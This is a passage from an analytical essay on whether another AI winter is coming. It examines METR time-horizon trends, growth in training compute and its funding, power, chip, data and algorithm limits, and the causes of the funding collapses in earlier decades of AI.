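A fixed set of S-curves gives a slowing exponential, so steady exponential growth requires new technologies to keep arriving. Suppose each new method multiplies the time horizon by ten over two years and then gives nothing more, and another method arrives just as the last one runs out. The time horizon still rises tenfold every two years, even though the gains from each method level off. This is equivalent to doubling every 7.2 months, almost exactly METR's long-run trend.

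Evidence that a particular method is levelling off is therefore not enough to refute premise 3. Larger models might give smaller gains, and reasoning might later do the same, while the overall curve continues. But extending the curve assumes that the next method will arrive in time and be about as good as the last one. Ge and colleagues accept that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, but correctly note that nothing guarantees more of them. Still, a decade of regular breakthroughs is better evidence for another in the next few years than a fitted inflection date is against it.

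### Faster than exponential growth

Some forecasters think the exponential is too cautious. On their curves, each doubling takes less time than the one before, usually because AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario includes such a curve, which showed an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025 GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes, and a commenter in tdo's thread took this as strong evidence against the curve. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so the forecast was only a few months early, although METR had changed its suite in the meantime.

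Another measure shows steadier growth. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it remains usable after a single test is saturated. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from 142 for o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 14 points a year. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, which would mean a doubling about every four months. By that rule, linear growth on the index is exponential growth in time horizons, and the index showed no slowdown by September 2026. That is only three months after the inflection date in the two-part model, so the lack of a slowdown is weak evidence.

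The index can't prove that capability is growing exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this would require a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature, and he thinks no such scale exists for AI. The same curve can look exponential in hours and straight in index points, and neither unit is more correct. This is less of a problem for the argument about winters, because customers pay for particular kinds of work, and hours of work are at least a unit they understand.

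The strongest evidence for an acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusually close access to the company. According to Naam, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and judged that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives the uncertainty interval as about 1.3 to 3. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

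Growth is faster than exponential only if the slope keeps increasing, so a single change of slope doesn't qualify. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But one doubling of speed over one year is very little data for a curve of that kind, and less than Ge and colleagues had for theirs.

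Naam's main objection is that all these charts exaggerate what AI does in real jobs. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark trends imply horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, and he adds that the gap is growing.

OpenAI's own figures look much better at first. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October the estimated success of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Both sets of figures can be right. Putting OpenAI's percentages into METR's formula, with a typical length of 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 for the longer, gives these rough horizons:

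| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Two groups of tasks are too few to give exact values, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of task lengths OpenAI reported. But the October result is very close to Naam's 16 minutes. At OpenAI, agents became much more likely to finish a long task, which is what METR's usual chart measures, but the length of task they could finish reliably hardly changed.

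## What the growth in computing power depends on

Each generation of models on METR's chart took far more computing power to train than the last. Anyone who extends the chart therefore assumes, often without saying so, that training compute will keep growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of current estimates updated in November 2026, puts this growth at about fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020. Most of the growth has come from higher spending, and a smaller part from better chips.

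### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

The computation in a training run is a product of four factors:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training software manages to use. Epoch AI estimated how quickly the other three factors have grown in leading models since 2018:

| Cause | Growth in a year | Share of the growth |
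|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 times | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 27% |

The factors multiply, so their shares are calculated from logarithms (and total 101% because of rounding). Utilisation grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but that figure comes from only 22 models, and the true growth may be zero. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so it has little room left to grow.

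Using more chips, or running them for longer, costs more money. Faster chips also cost more. Nvidia's GB300 is roughly 200 times as fast as its P100 of 2016, but it costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so Epoch AI puts the gain in speed per dollar at about 37 times.

For the argument about winters, splitting the growth into just two causes is more useful: how much companies spend, and how much computing each dollar buys. If price-performance doubles every 2.1 years, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year as it did the year before. For compute to grow fivefold a year, spending must then grow 3.6-fold a year, and cheaper computing accounts for only a fifth of the growth.

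Chips account for a slightly larger share of the growth in Epoch AI's latest figures, though spending still accounts for about three-quarters. Price-performance improved by a factor of 1.49 a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years, while the cost of training a leading model has been rising by a factor of 3.5 a year. Multiplied together, these come to 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in compute.

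| Assumption | Growth in compute a year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trend continues | 5 times | 17 months |
| Flat spending, price-performance doubles every 2.1 years | 1.39 times | 7.0 years |
| Flat spending, Epoch AI's latest estimate | 1.49 times | 5.8 years |
| Flat spending, bottom of Epoch AI's interval | 1.36 times | 7.5 years |
| Flat spending, top of Epoch AI's interval | 1.66 times | 4.5 years |

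The averages hide very uneven progress. From 2023 to mid-2024, price-performance rose only 6% a year, a rate at which a tenfold gain would take about 40 years. Price-performance then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Extrapolating from either period alone would have given a very inaccurate forecast.

Longer training runs will probably stop contributing soon. Suppose a run must finish by a fixed date. A longer run has to start earlier, with worse chips and worse methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L achieves an amount proportional to

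L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that chips improve 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold. This makes g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 1.40, so the best length is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. At the recent rate of lengthening, the longest runs would get there around May 2027, although the 90% interval stretches from August 2025 to September 2029. Without that lengthening, which Epoch AI puts at 1.4 times a year since 2020, fivefold growth in training compute would become about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by buying more chips, if they had the money.

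### Does extending the trend assume the conclusion?

Most of the growth in compute comes from rising spending, so the earlier objection that the argument is circular applies to most of the trend. Extending the trend assumes that spending will keep rising. That is a large assumption, because if the cost of the largest training run kept growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, it would be 525 times higher after five years.

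This objection is correct about growth from higher spending, but not about growth from cheaper chips, which would continue even if budgets were flat. If spending halved, as in Grunewald's definition of a winter, cheaper chips would make up for it in about 1.7 years. This might take longer, because chipmakers pay for new designs out of sales, which would fall in a slump. But most of the money now goes to Nvidia, which has high profit margins and could afford to cut its prices.

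The objection also fails for hardware that companies have already installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100s, and that the total had tripled that year. About 13 million of the 20 million were therefore new. Suppose that spending on chips had stayed at its 2025 level, or had halved at once and stayed there, while a dollar bought 1.49 times as much each year and nobody threw out old chips:

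| End of year | Flat spending (millions of H100s) | Halved spending (millions of H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 20 |
| 2026 | 40 | 30 |
| 2027 | 70 | 45 |
| 2028 | 114 | 67 |

After three years of an AI winter, the world would have more than three times as much AI computing power as before. These figures aren't forecasts, since spending rose in 2026 and companies retire old chips, but they show how much computing power could grow while funding collapsed.

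Part of the trend therefore avoids circularity, but this doesn't help the argument against a winter much. If computing power would keep growing during a winter, its growth isn't evidence that no winter is coming. Shakirov's table of supercomputers already suggested this. Growth in computing power can only make a winter less likely through premise 5, by giving customers better or cheaper products to pay for.

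The objection would be much weaker if those customers were paying for the growth themselves, because the growth would then depend less on investors' patience. Some of them are. In December 2025, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic's optimistic projection for the year was $4.5 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $5.2 billion, which implies costs of more than twice its revenue. By May 2026 its annualised revenue was above $47 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, or about $40 billion a year. Its revenue could apparently cover that spending, though the company has other costs. OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Annualised revenue scales up a recent period to a full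 year, so it can fall quickly if customers leave.

Capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which build the data centres, has grown about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow has grown about 23%. Epoch AI calculated that capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and Advisor Perspectives (2026), an investment commentary site, reports that it began to do so in the second. These companies are still very profitable, and their existing businesses pay for most of the construction, but to keep increasing their spending they will have to use savings, borrow or sell shares.

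So far, lenders have been willing to finance the growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion to buy chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, and the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, which seems right for the next year or two. But these investors are lending against revenue that Anthropic hasn't earned yet. If they stopped expecting that revenue, they would stop lending, and that could start an AI winter.

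Leading AI companies can also increase their compute for a while without an increase in total spending, by taking over chips that others use now. Anthropic and OpenAI together used about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the total. Continued fourfold growth would require the industry's capital expenditure, already approaching $1 trillion a year, to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

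### Garfinkel's pessimistic reading

In its 2018 post "AI and Compute", OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest AI projects had been doubling about every three months. Many readers took this as a sign that very capable AI was closer than they had thought. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, used it to argue that human-level AI in the near term was plausible.

In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Ben Garfinkel argued that the same data could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. If people had underestimated how fast computing power was growing, they had overestimated how much progress each increase produced. Suppose you believed that the progress of the previous few years had taken ten times as much computation, and then learned that it had taken 10,000 times as much. Each tenfold increase would have produced only a quarter as much progress as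 you thought. The cost of computation would also be rising faster than you thought, so the growth in computing power would have to stop sooner. Garfinkel concluded that we should expect progress to slow fairly soon and be underwhelmed by the progress so far.

He pointed out that people usually treat rapidly rising inputs as bad news. The drug industry, for example, worries that spending on drug research has grown exponentially while the development of new drugs has stayed steady.

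Garfinkel allowed for one exception. If human-level AI mostly required a fixed amount of computation, such as the amount the brain is estimated to perform, faster growth would bring it sooner even if the returns so far had been poor. But this argument would require a good estimate of the amount, enough money to reach it, and a reason to think computation was nearly all that was missing. He found it very difficult to make a convincing case for all three.

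He was right that the growth couldn't last. In the 2020 talk *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, the AI Impacts researcher Asya Bergal put the growth rate at about 11.5 times a year and estimated that the largest experiment of 2018 had cost about $10 million. If spending alone had continued the trend, the largest experiment of 2022 would have cost $175 billion, which is nearly 1% of the US economy and far more than anyone spent.

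Growth has slowed a lot since then. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero took about 10²³ FLOP in October 2017, and xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, took about 5 × 10²⁶ in July 2025. That is a 5,000-fold increase, or about threefold a year, whereas the 2018 trend would have given an increase of more than 100 million times. This comparison exaggerates the slowdown, because AlphaGo Zero's practice games took an unusual amount of computation. Epoch AI leaves it out of its trend because including it makes growth look faster before 2017 and slower afterwards.

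Garfinkel also expected that we would be underwhelmed, which turned out to be wrong. Compute grew far more slowly than OpenAI's trend line, yet the time horizons METR measured rose from seconds to hours. Either computing power produced more progress than he had reason to expect, or better methods made up for the slower growth.

His reasoning still applies to the present boom. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) warn that much of the recent progress on difficult benchmarks has required more expensive models, so the scores may distort how much performance a dollar buys. But they also find that the price of reaching any given score has fallen by a factor of about five to ten a year. The best models are getting more expensive, while last year's performance is soon available for a fraction of the price.

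### Electricity

AI computing uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest single sites are close to one gigawatt. Since mid-2024, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. These rates imply that computing per watt at the largest sites grows by a factor of about 1.4 each year, which agrees with other estimates of how fast chips are becoming more efficient.

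If the record for power kept doubling at this rate, a single site would use about 28 gigawatts in four years. That is comparable to what all AI computing uses now, so a single site is unlikely to use that much. Developers could instead spread a training run over several sites, which is harder to engineer but doesn't need one enormous power connection.

The price of electricity has little effect on the total cost of a large data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Even if electricity made up the whole operating cost and its price doubled, the increase would be small compared with the cost of the chips. Getting a large grid connection, along with the permits and equipment, is a bigger obstacle, and companies with sites that already have these can charge a lot for them.

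Gigawatt data centres take about two years to build, so current projects give some idea of capacity up to 2028. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest in late 2026, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the capacity of 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing larger opens before then, the largest site's capacity will have taken at least eleven months to double, compared with seven recently. Growth would still be much faster than improvements in chips alone would allow.

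### Chips and memory

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The shortage in 2025 was of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, not of the processors themselves, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. High-bandwidth memory feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy, and advanced packaging joins the memory and the processor into one unit. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

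Recent rises in rental prices are a problem for anyone who relies on falling prices. The estimate that price-performance rises 49% a year uses sales only up to the end of 2025. By May 2026, renting a graphics chip for an hour cost about 30% more than at the start of the year, so companies that rented their chips were getting less for their money.

Supply can still grow quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the chips Broadcom ships for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But demand has been growing faster. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the supply of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold, though it notes that the two are hard to compare. A shortage caused by too many customers wanting to pay would slow the growth of computing power, but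 it would be almost the opposite of an AI winter.

### Training data

The datasets used for large language models tripled in size each year up to late 2024, according to Our World in Data. Longterm Wiki gives Epoch AI's estimate of the total stock of high-quality text as about 300 trillion tokens, which developers would use up between 2026 and 2032. If datasets keep tripling each year, a developer that starts with 15 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in about 2.7 years.

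*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a computational neuroscientist, argues that data is the most important limit, because without more data, faster chips and better algorithms would only produce the same models sooner. It cites DeepMind's 2022 finding that more computation is worthwhile only with more data. Developers could collect more data by recording everything people see and do, but the post argues that books already contain most of what is worth learning. Programs that play Go can generate their own data because a computer can simulate the game perfectly, but nobody can simulate the real world that well.

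The post's timing was too pessimistic. In a reply to a comment, its author reported an estimate that high-quality text would run out the following year, but models have kept improving. One reason is that developers now also train models on model-written solutions that have been checked automatically. Much research can't be checked this way, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did badly at such research. So a shortage of text may not stop progress, but it could make progress more uneven, with the largest gains in work that is easy to check.

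### How far better algorithms can replace spending

With better algorithms, a model needs less computation to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed falls threefold a year, with an interval from twofold to sixfold. A threefold fall lets the same chips do the work of three times as many. *But won't we run out of data before AI goes all the way?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell about 2.8-fold a year. The fall in prices that Gundlach and colleagues found is faster, but it also reflects cheaper chips and possibly lower profit margins, and it measures the cost of running models, not training them.

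The uncertainty becomes very large over longer periods. After five years, computation would be 32 times as effective if its effectiveness doubled every year, but 7,776 times as effective if it grew sixfold every year.

Sceptics expect the gains to run out. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* compares AI with sorting algorithms, which improved greatly between 1956 and 1959 but only slightly in the decades since. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that much more efficient methods must be possible, because people learn from far less data than language models need and run on about 100 watts. The forum post suggests that much of the brain's training may have happened through evolution, with a person's own experience only the last part of it. Even so, the brain shows that an efficient learner can exist, though not how long it would take to build one.

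Combining the estimates for algorithms with those for computing power shows how much a flat budget would slow things down:

| Improvement in algorithms a year | Time to a tenfold gain, flat spending | Time to a tenfold gain, recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 years | 17 months |
| Twofold | 25 months | 12 months |
| Threefold | 18 months | 10 months |
| Sixfold | 13 months | 8 months |

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a flat budget would lengthen the time needed for a tenfold combined gain in algorithms and computing power from 10 months to 18. That slowdown is substantial, but much smaller than the one in computing power alone, where the time would rise from 17 months to nearly six years. Continued progress therefore doesn't require continued growth in spending, which is the best answer to the objection that the argument is circular.

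Better algorithms are less likely to make up for lost computing power if the cause is a fall in spending. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips, and the most sought-after researchers earn millions of dollars a year. A company that lost half its funding would run fewer experiments with fewer people, so algorithms would probably improve more slowly when improvement was most needed.

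Better algorithms can also reduce revenue. If the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year, a company that offers only last year's performance has to sell five to ten times as much to earn the same revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have avoided this so far because customers keep moving to newer, more expensive models. If the best models stopped improving while cheap ones continued to catch up, prices would keep falling, customers would have little reason to pay extra for the best models, and revenue could shrink.

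## The two earlier AI winters

Premise 4 is that the earlier winters came when computers were far too weak for the job. To test it, we need to know why the funders stopped paying. Besides weak computers, the possible reasons are methods that didn't scale, too few paying users, and dependence on a few funders who could all withdraw at once.

### Forecasts with deadlines

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, quotes a broader forecast from 1960, when Simon expected that machines could take over every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years". In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be capable of any work a man could do within 20 years. The 1960 and 1965 deadlines both ran out in 1985. Marvin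 Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

The chess forecast came true in 1997, 30 years late. Nothing close to the machine Simon described existed in 1985.

Haigh thinks AI researchers needed forecasts like these to persuade a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close, because their computers were expensive and their programs had no clear commercial use. Hans Moravec told the writer Daniel Crevier that researchers who had fallen short of one proposal felt they couldn't promise less in the next, so they promised more.

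### Machine translation, 1966

Machine translation lost its funding first. In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated 49 selected Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words. The Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation funded machine translation research for about a decade, then asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC).

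*Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the committee ALPAC, starts with human translators, who were plentiful. About 500 were registered for work at the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

Machine translation was also slow. According to *ALPAC* (Hutchins 1996), documents took 109 days to pass through the Air Force's system, mainly because people had to correct and prepare the output. Outside contractors took at least 65 days. Uncorrected output took about twice as long to read as a good human translation, so the committee calculated that a human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

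ALPAC printed samples from four recent systems and remarked that the sentences from 1954 were more readable. Hutchins objects that this compares general systems, two of them still experimental, with a program built for a few chosen sentences. The comparison is therefore unfair to the engineers, but it is good evidence that the method didn't scale. The 1954 program used a vocabulary of 250 words, and ten years of better computers had not made the method work on ordinary scientific prose. A faster machine running the same programs would have saved little of the 109 days.

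ALPAC put government spending on machine translation and related subjects at $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks only $12–13 million of this went to American research on machine translation. ALPAC's chairman asked for $2.5–3 million a year for basic research on language and computers, more than machine translation had received in an average year by either figure. Funders mostly remembered the report's criticism, and substantial American funding for machine translation stopped for about 20 years. Some projects had ended before the report, though, and one at the University of Texas lasted until 1975.

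There was no pressing need for the product, it cost more than the human version, and three agencies that had coordinated their spending followed the same advice.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

McCarthy points out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Britain's Science Research Council was the main funder of the country's university science. In 1972 the council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who did not work in AI, to assess the field. Haigh says it wanted grounds to withdraw funding from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. Lighthill spent two months on his survey, which the council published with replies from other scientists as *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

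Lighthill saw some respectable progress in practical automation and in computer models of the brain, but he was scathing about the work meant to connect them, which included robots and general problem-solving programs. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that this work was basic research with its own clear aim of finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour.

Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. If a program considers b options at each step and looks d steps ahead, it has to examine b^d possibilities. A faster computer therefore buys surprisingly little:

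extra steps = log(speed-up) / log(b)

Chess offers about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A computer 1,000 times as fast could search only 1.9 moves further ahead, counting each player's moves separately. The thirtyfold gain in Shakirov's table of supercomputers would add slightly less than one move. Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving the combinatorial explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

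If he was right, premise 4 is wrong about the methods of the time, because no realistic computer would have rescued them. Toosi, Saboury and colleagues (2022) agree, writing in *A Brief History of AI* that researchers commonly assumed bigger problems needed only faster hardware and more memory, until computational complexity theory showed otherwise.

McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. They had, but their main way around it was to write human knowledge of each subject into the program. Lighthill saw this dependence as a serious setback for the goal of general machine intelligence.

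Chess shows the limits of Lighthill's argument. In 1972 the best programs played like county club players, and masters beat them easily. His forecast covered the next 25 years, and at the end of that period Deep Blue beat Kasparov, using the same basic approach on an enormously faster machine. Programs can also skip lines of play that can't affect the result. In the best case this cuts the effective number of options per move from 35 to about six, so a thousandfold speed-up lets a program look nearly four moves further ahead instead of two. When each extra move of foresight improves play a lot, exponential growth in computing power can overcome the exponential growth in lines of play.

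Language was harder. The most admired program of the day was Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which answered typed questions about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill praised it but noted that a large computer had been just enough for a slow conversation about blocks. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program never worked reliably, even in its tiny world. A faster computer would have sped up the conversation without making the program reliable.

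Lighthill also used researchers' forecasts against them. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge, and he advised comparing such claims with how earlier ones had turned out. He correctly predicted that highly general systems would not arrive in the twentieth century, but he also thought machine reading of handwriting was "completely out of reach", and post offices were using it by the 1990s.

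The British academic establishment, including the council, lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the £350 million Alvey programme, which the government started because it feared Japanese competition.

### DARPA's cuts, and whether there was a first winter

In the 1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or any commitment to particular results. Congress began to restrict military funding of basic research in 1969, and according to Haigh, a 1973 law limited ARPA to military needs. He attributes the law to worries during the Vietnam War about the military's power over universities.

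Disappointment also led DARPA to cut funding. Moravec recalled DARPA staff saying they would teach some researchers a lesson by cutting their contracts from $2 million a year to almost nothing. According to Crevier, DARPA cancelled a speech-recognition contract worth $3 million a year in 1974 because the system understood only sentences with the words in a particular order. Weak computers contributed to that limitation, though they had nothing to do with the law of 1973.

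Haigh doubts that this period was a winter. By his count, SIGART, the AI group of the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, or about 23% a year, in what should have been the worst years of the winter. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Mentions of AI in books also rose steadily through the 1970s. In his view, the cuts hurt a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the histories.

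Haigh's membership figures are good evidence that interest in AI rose during the 1970s, though joining a society costs little and isn't evidence of research funding. Since a winter, as defined here, needs a lasting fall in both funding and interest, the 1970s look more like a funding crisis in Britain and at a few American laboratories. That leaves only one clear AI winter, which is very little evidence for any theory of what causes them.

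### Expert systems

The boom before the second winter came from expert systems. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists, turned what they knew into if-then rules, ran the rules on test cases, and went back to the specialists whenever the program made a mistake.

The showpiece was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the computer maker DEC. It began with 480 rules and worked out how to configure the computers customers ordered. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM). Toosi and colleagues instead credit XCON with $40 million of revenue over nearly four years, and other accounts give savings of $40 million over six years.

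The difference matters because by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total would be $5.9 million. That is small compared with $40 million a year, but it is nearly all of the $6.7 million a year that the lowest account implies. (The 59 maintained DEC's other expert systems too, so XCON's share was smaller.)

Most companies did worse than DEC. They had bought software to replace scarce experts, but then had to hire AI specialists to maintain it, and a shortage of those specialists had driven up their wages. Haigh compares this software with relational databases, which came out of similar laboratories and reached the market at about the same time. Database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses. Both industries had the same computers available, so weak hardware is a poor explanation for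 why only one collapsed.

### Lisp machines

Developers wrote many expert systems in Lisp, a programming language that ordinary computers ran slowly. Symbolics and other companies sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it. By 1987 general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others ran Lisp well enough at a lower price, and the market for the specialized machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed within a year.

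This part of the winter happened because computers got better. Cheaper machines should have helped the companies that sold expert systems, since their customers could spend less on hardware. Those companies declined anyway, so the price of hardware probably wasn't their main problem.

### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

In 1981 Japan's trade ministry set aside $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, though Toosi and colleagues put the government's ten-year plan at more than $1.3 billion. The project's goals included computers that could hold conversations, translate, interpret pictures and reason like people. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading promoter of expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Britain, Europe and the United States started their own programmes. The Japanese project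 had not met its goals by 1991 and ended in June 1992.

DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983, which had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions by 1985. According to Haigh, it rested on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. This assumption is very close to premise 4, and DARPA tested it by also paying for better hardware.

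The hardware improved, but most of the AI projects disappointed. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI spending deeply. DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle at the end of that year. Federal budget cuts also contributed.

DARPA then moved its computing research towards high-performance computing. It still funded faster computers but no longer expected them to make AI work. This helps explain why the supercomputers in Shakirov's table improved so quickly during the winter.

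One of the surviving projects, a military planning program called DART, did so well in the Gulf War of 1991 that DARPA estimated it had repaid the agency's entire investment in AI. According to Premise 5, money follows capability, but here the most valuable result came after the cuts.

Interest fell along with funding this time. Haigh calls the whole period a two-decade slump and reports that by 2010 books mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak. The slump may not have been worldwide, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

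### Was computing power the missing input?

Moravec argued in 1976 that computers were still millions of times too weak for intelligence. He compared computing power to an aircraft engine's horsepower, which must reach some threshold before even a clever design can fly. He held that almost any design would fly with power far above that threshold.

The later success of neural networks is the best evidence for his view. Chawla, Nakov and colleagues point out in *Ten Years after ImageNet* (2022) that AlexNet's type of network was already old when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. They give two usual reasons for its sudden success: a huge set of labelled photographs, and graphics chips that made training practical.

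AlexNet trained for six days on two graphics chips, whose combined peak speed was about 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s. If older machines had used the same share of their peak speed, the same training would have taken:

| Computer | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 (1976) | 10⁸ | about 520 years |
| Cray Y-MP (1988) | 2 × 10⁹ | 26 years |
| CM-5 (1993) | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 10 months |

The network wouldn't even have fitted in the Cray-1's memory, because its 60 million parameters take up about 240 megabytes and the Cray-1 had 8, so nobody in the 1970s could have trained it with any amount of money. By 1993 it was barely possible for someone with sole use of the world's fastest computer for most of a year, but ImageNet did not exist yet.

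Even with more computing power, few AI researchers of the period would have tried neural networks. Haigh notes that the main AI textbooks dealt entirely with hand-written symbols and rules. One from 1983 dismissed neural networks in two sentences because no such program had met with any success. Researchers would at first have used the extra computing power on methods that suffered from the combinatorial explosion. Moravec could fairly reply that neural networks had failed partly because the machines were small, and that researchers changed their minds quickly once the machines were big enough.

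Weak computers explain much of why early AI couldn't do what its founders promised. A modern translation program would have resolved most of ALPAC's complaints, but nobody could have trained or run one in 1966.

Weak computers don't explain the funding cuts well, because computers were just as inadequate during the booms, when funders were generous. Funders withdrew when results fell short of their expectations, when products cost more than they saved, or when Congress changed the rules. A field with weak computers and modest promises could have kept its funding, as other parts of computer science did.

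Premise 4 is therefore true about capability but mostly wrong about funding. Today's hardware makes many of the old promises achievable, which removes one source of disappointment, but it doesn't stop people from making bigger promises. The planners of Strategic Computing had far better machines than Simon did in 1957 and still promised more than those machines could do.

### What has changed and what hasn't

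| | Cuts of 1966–1974 | Second winter | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main funders | A few government agencies | Governments and large companies | Technology companies, investors and lenders |
| Users | Almost none outside laboratories | Companies that could afford AI staff | Hundreds of millions of people, and many companies |
| Who maintains the software | Researchers | Mostly the customer | Mostly the seller |
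| A dated forecast | Simon: any human work by 1985 | Japan: machines that converse and translate by about 1991 | Amodei: powerful AI perhaps as early as 2026 |

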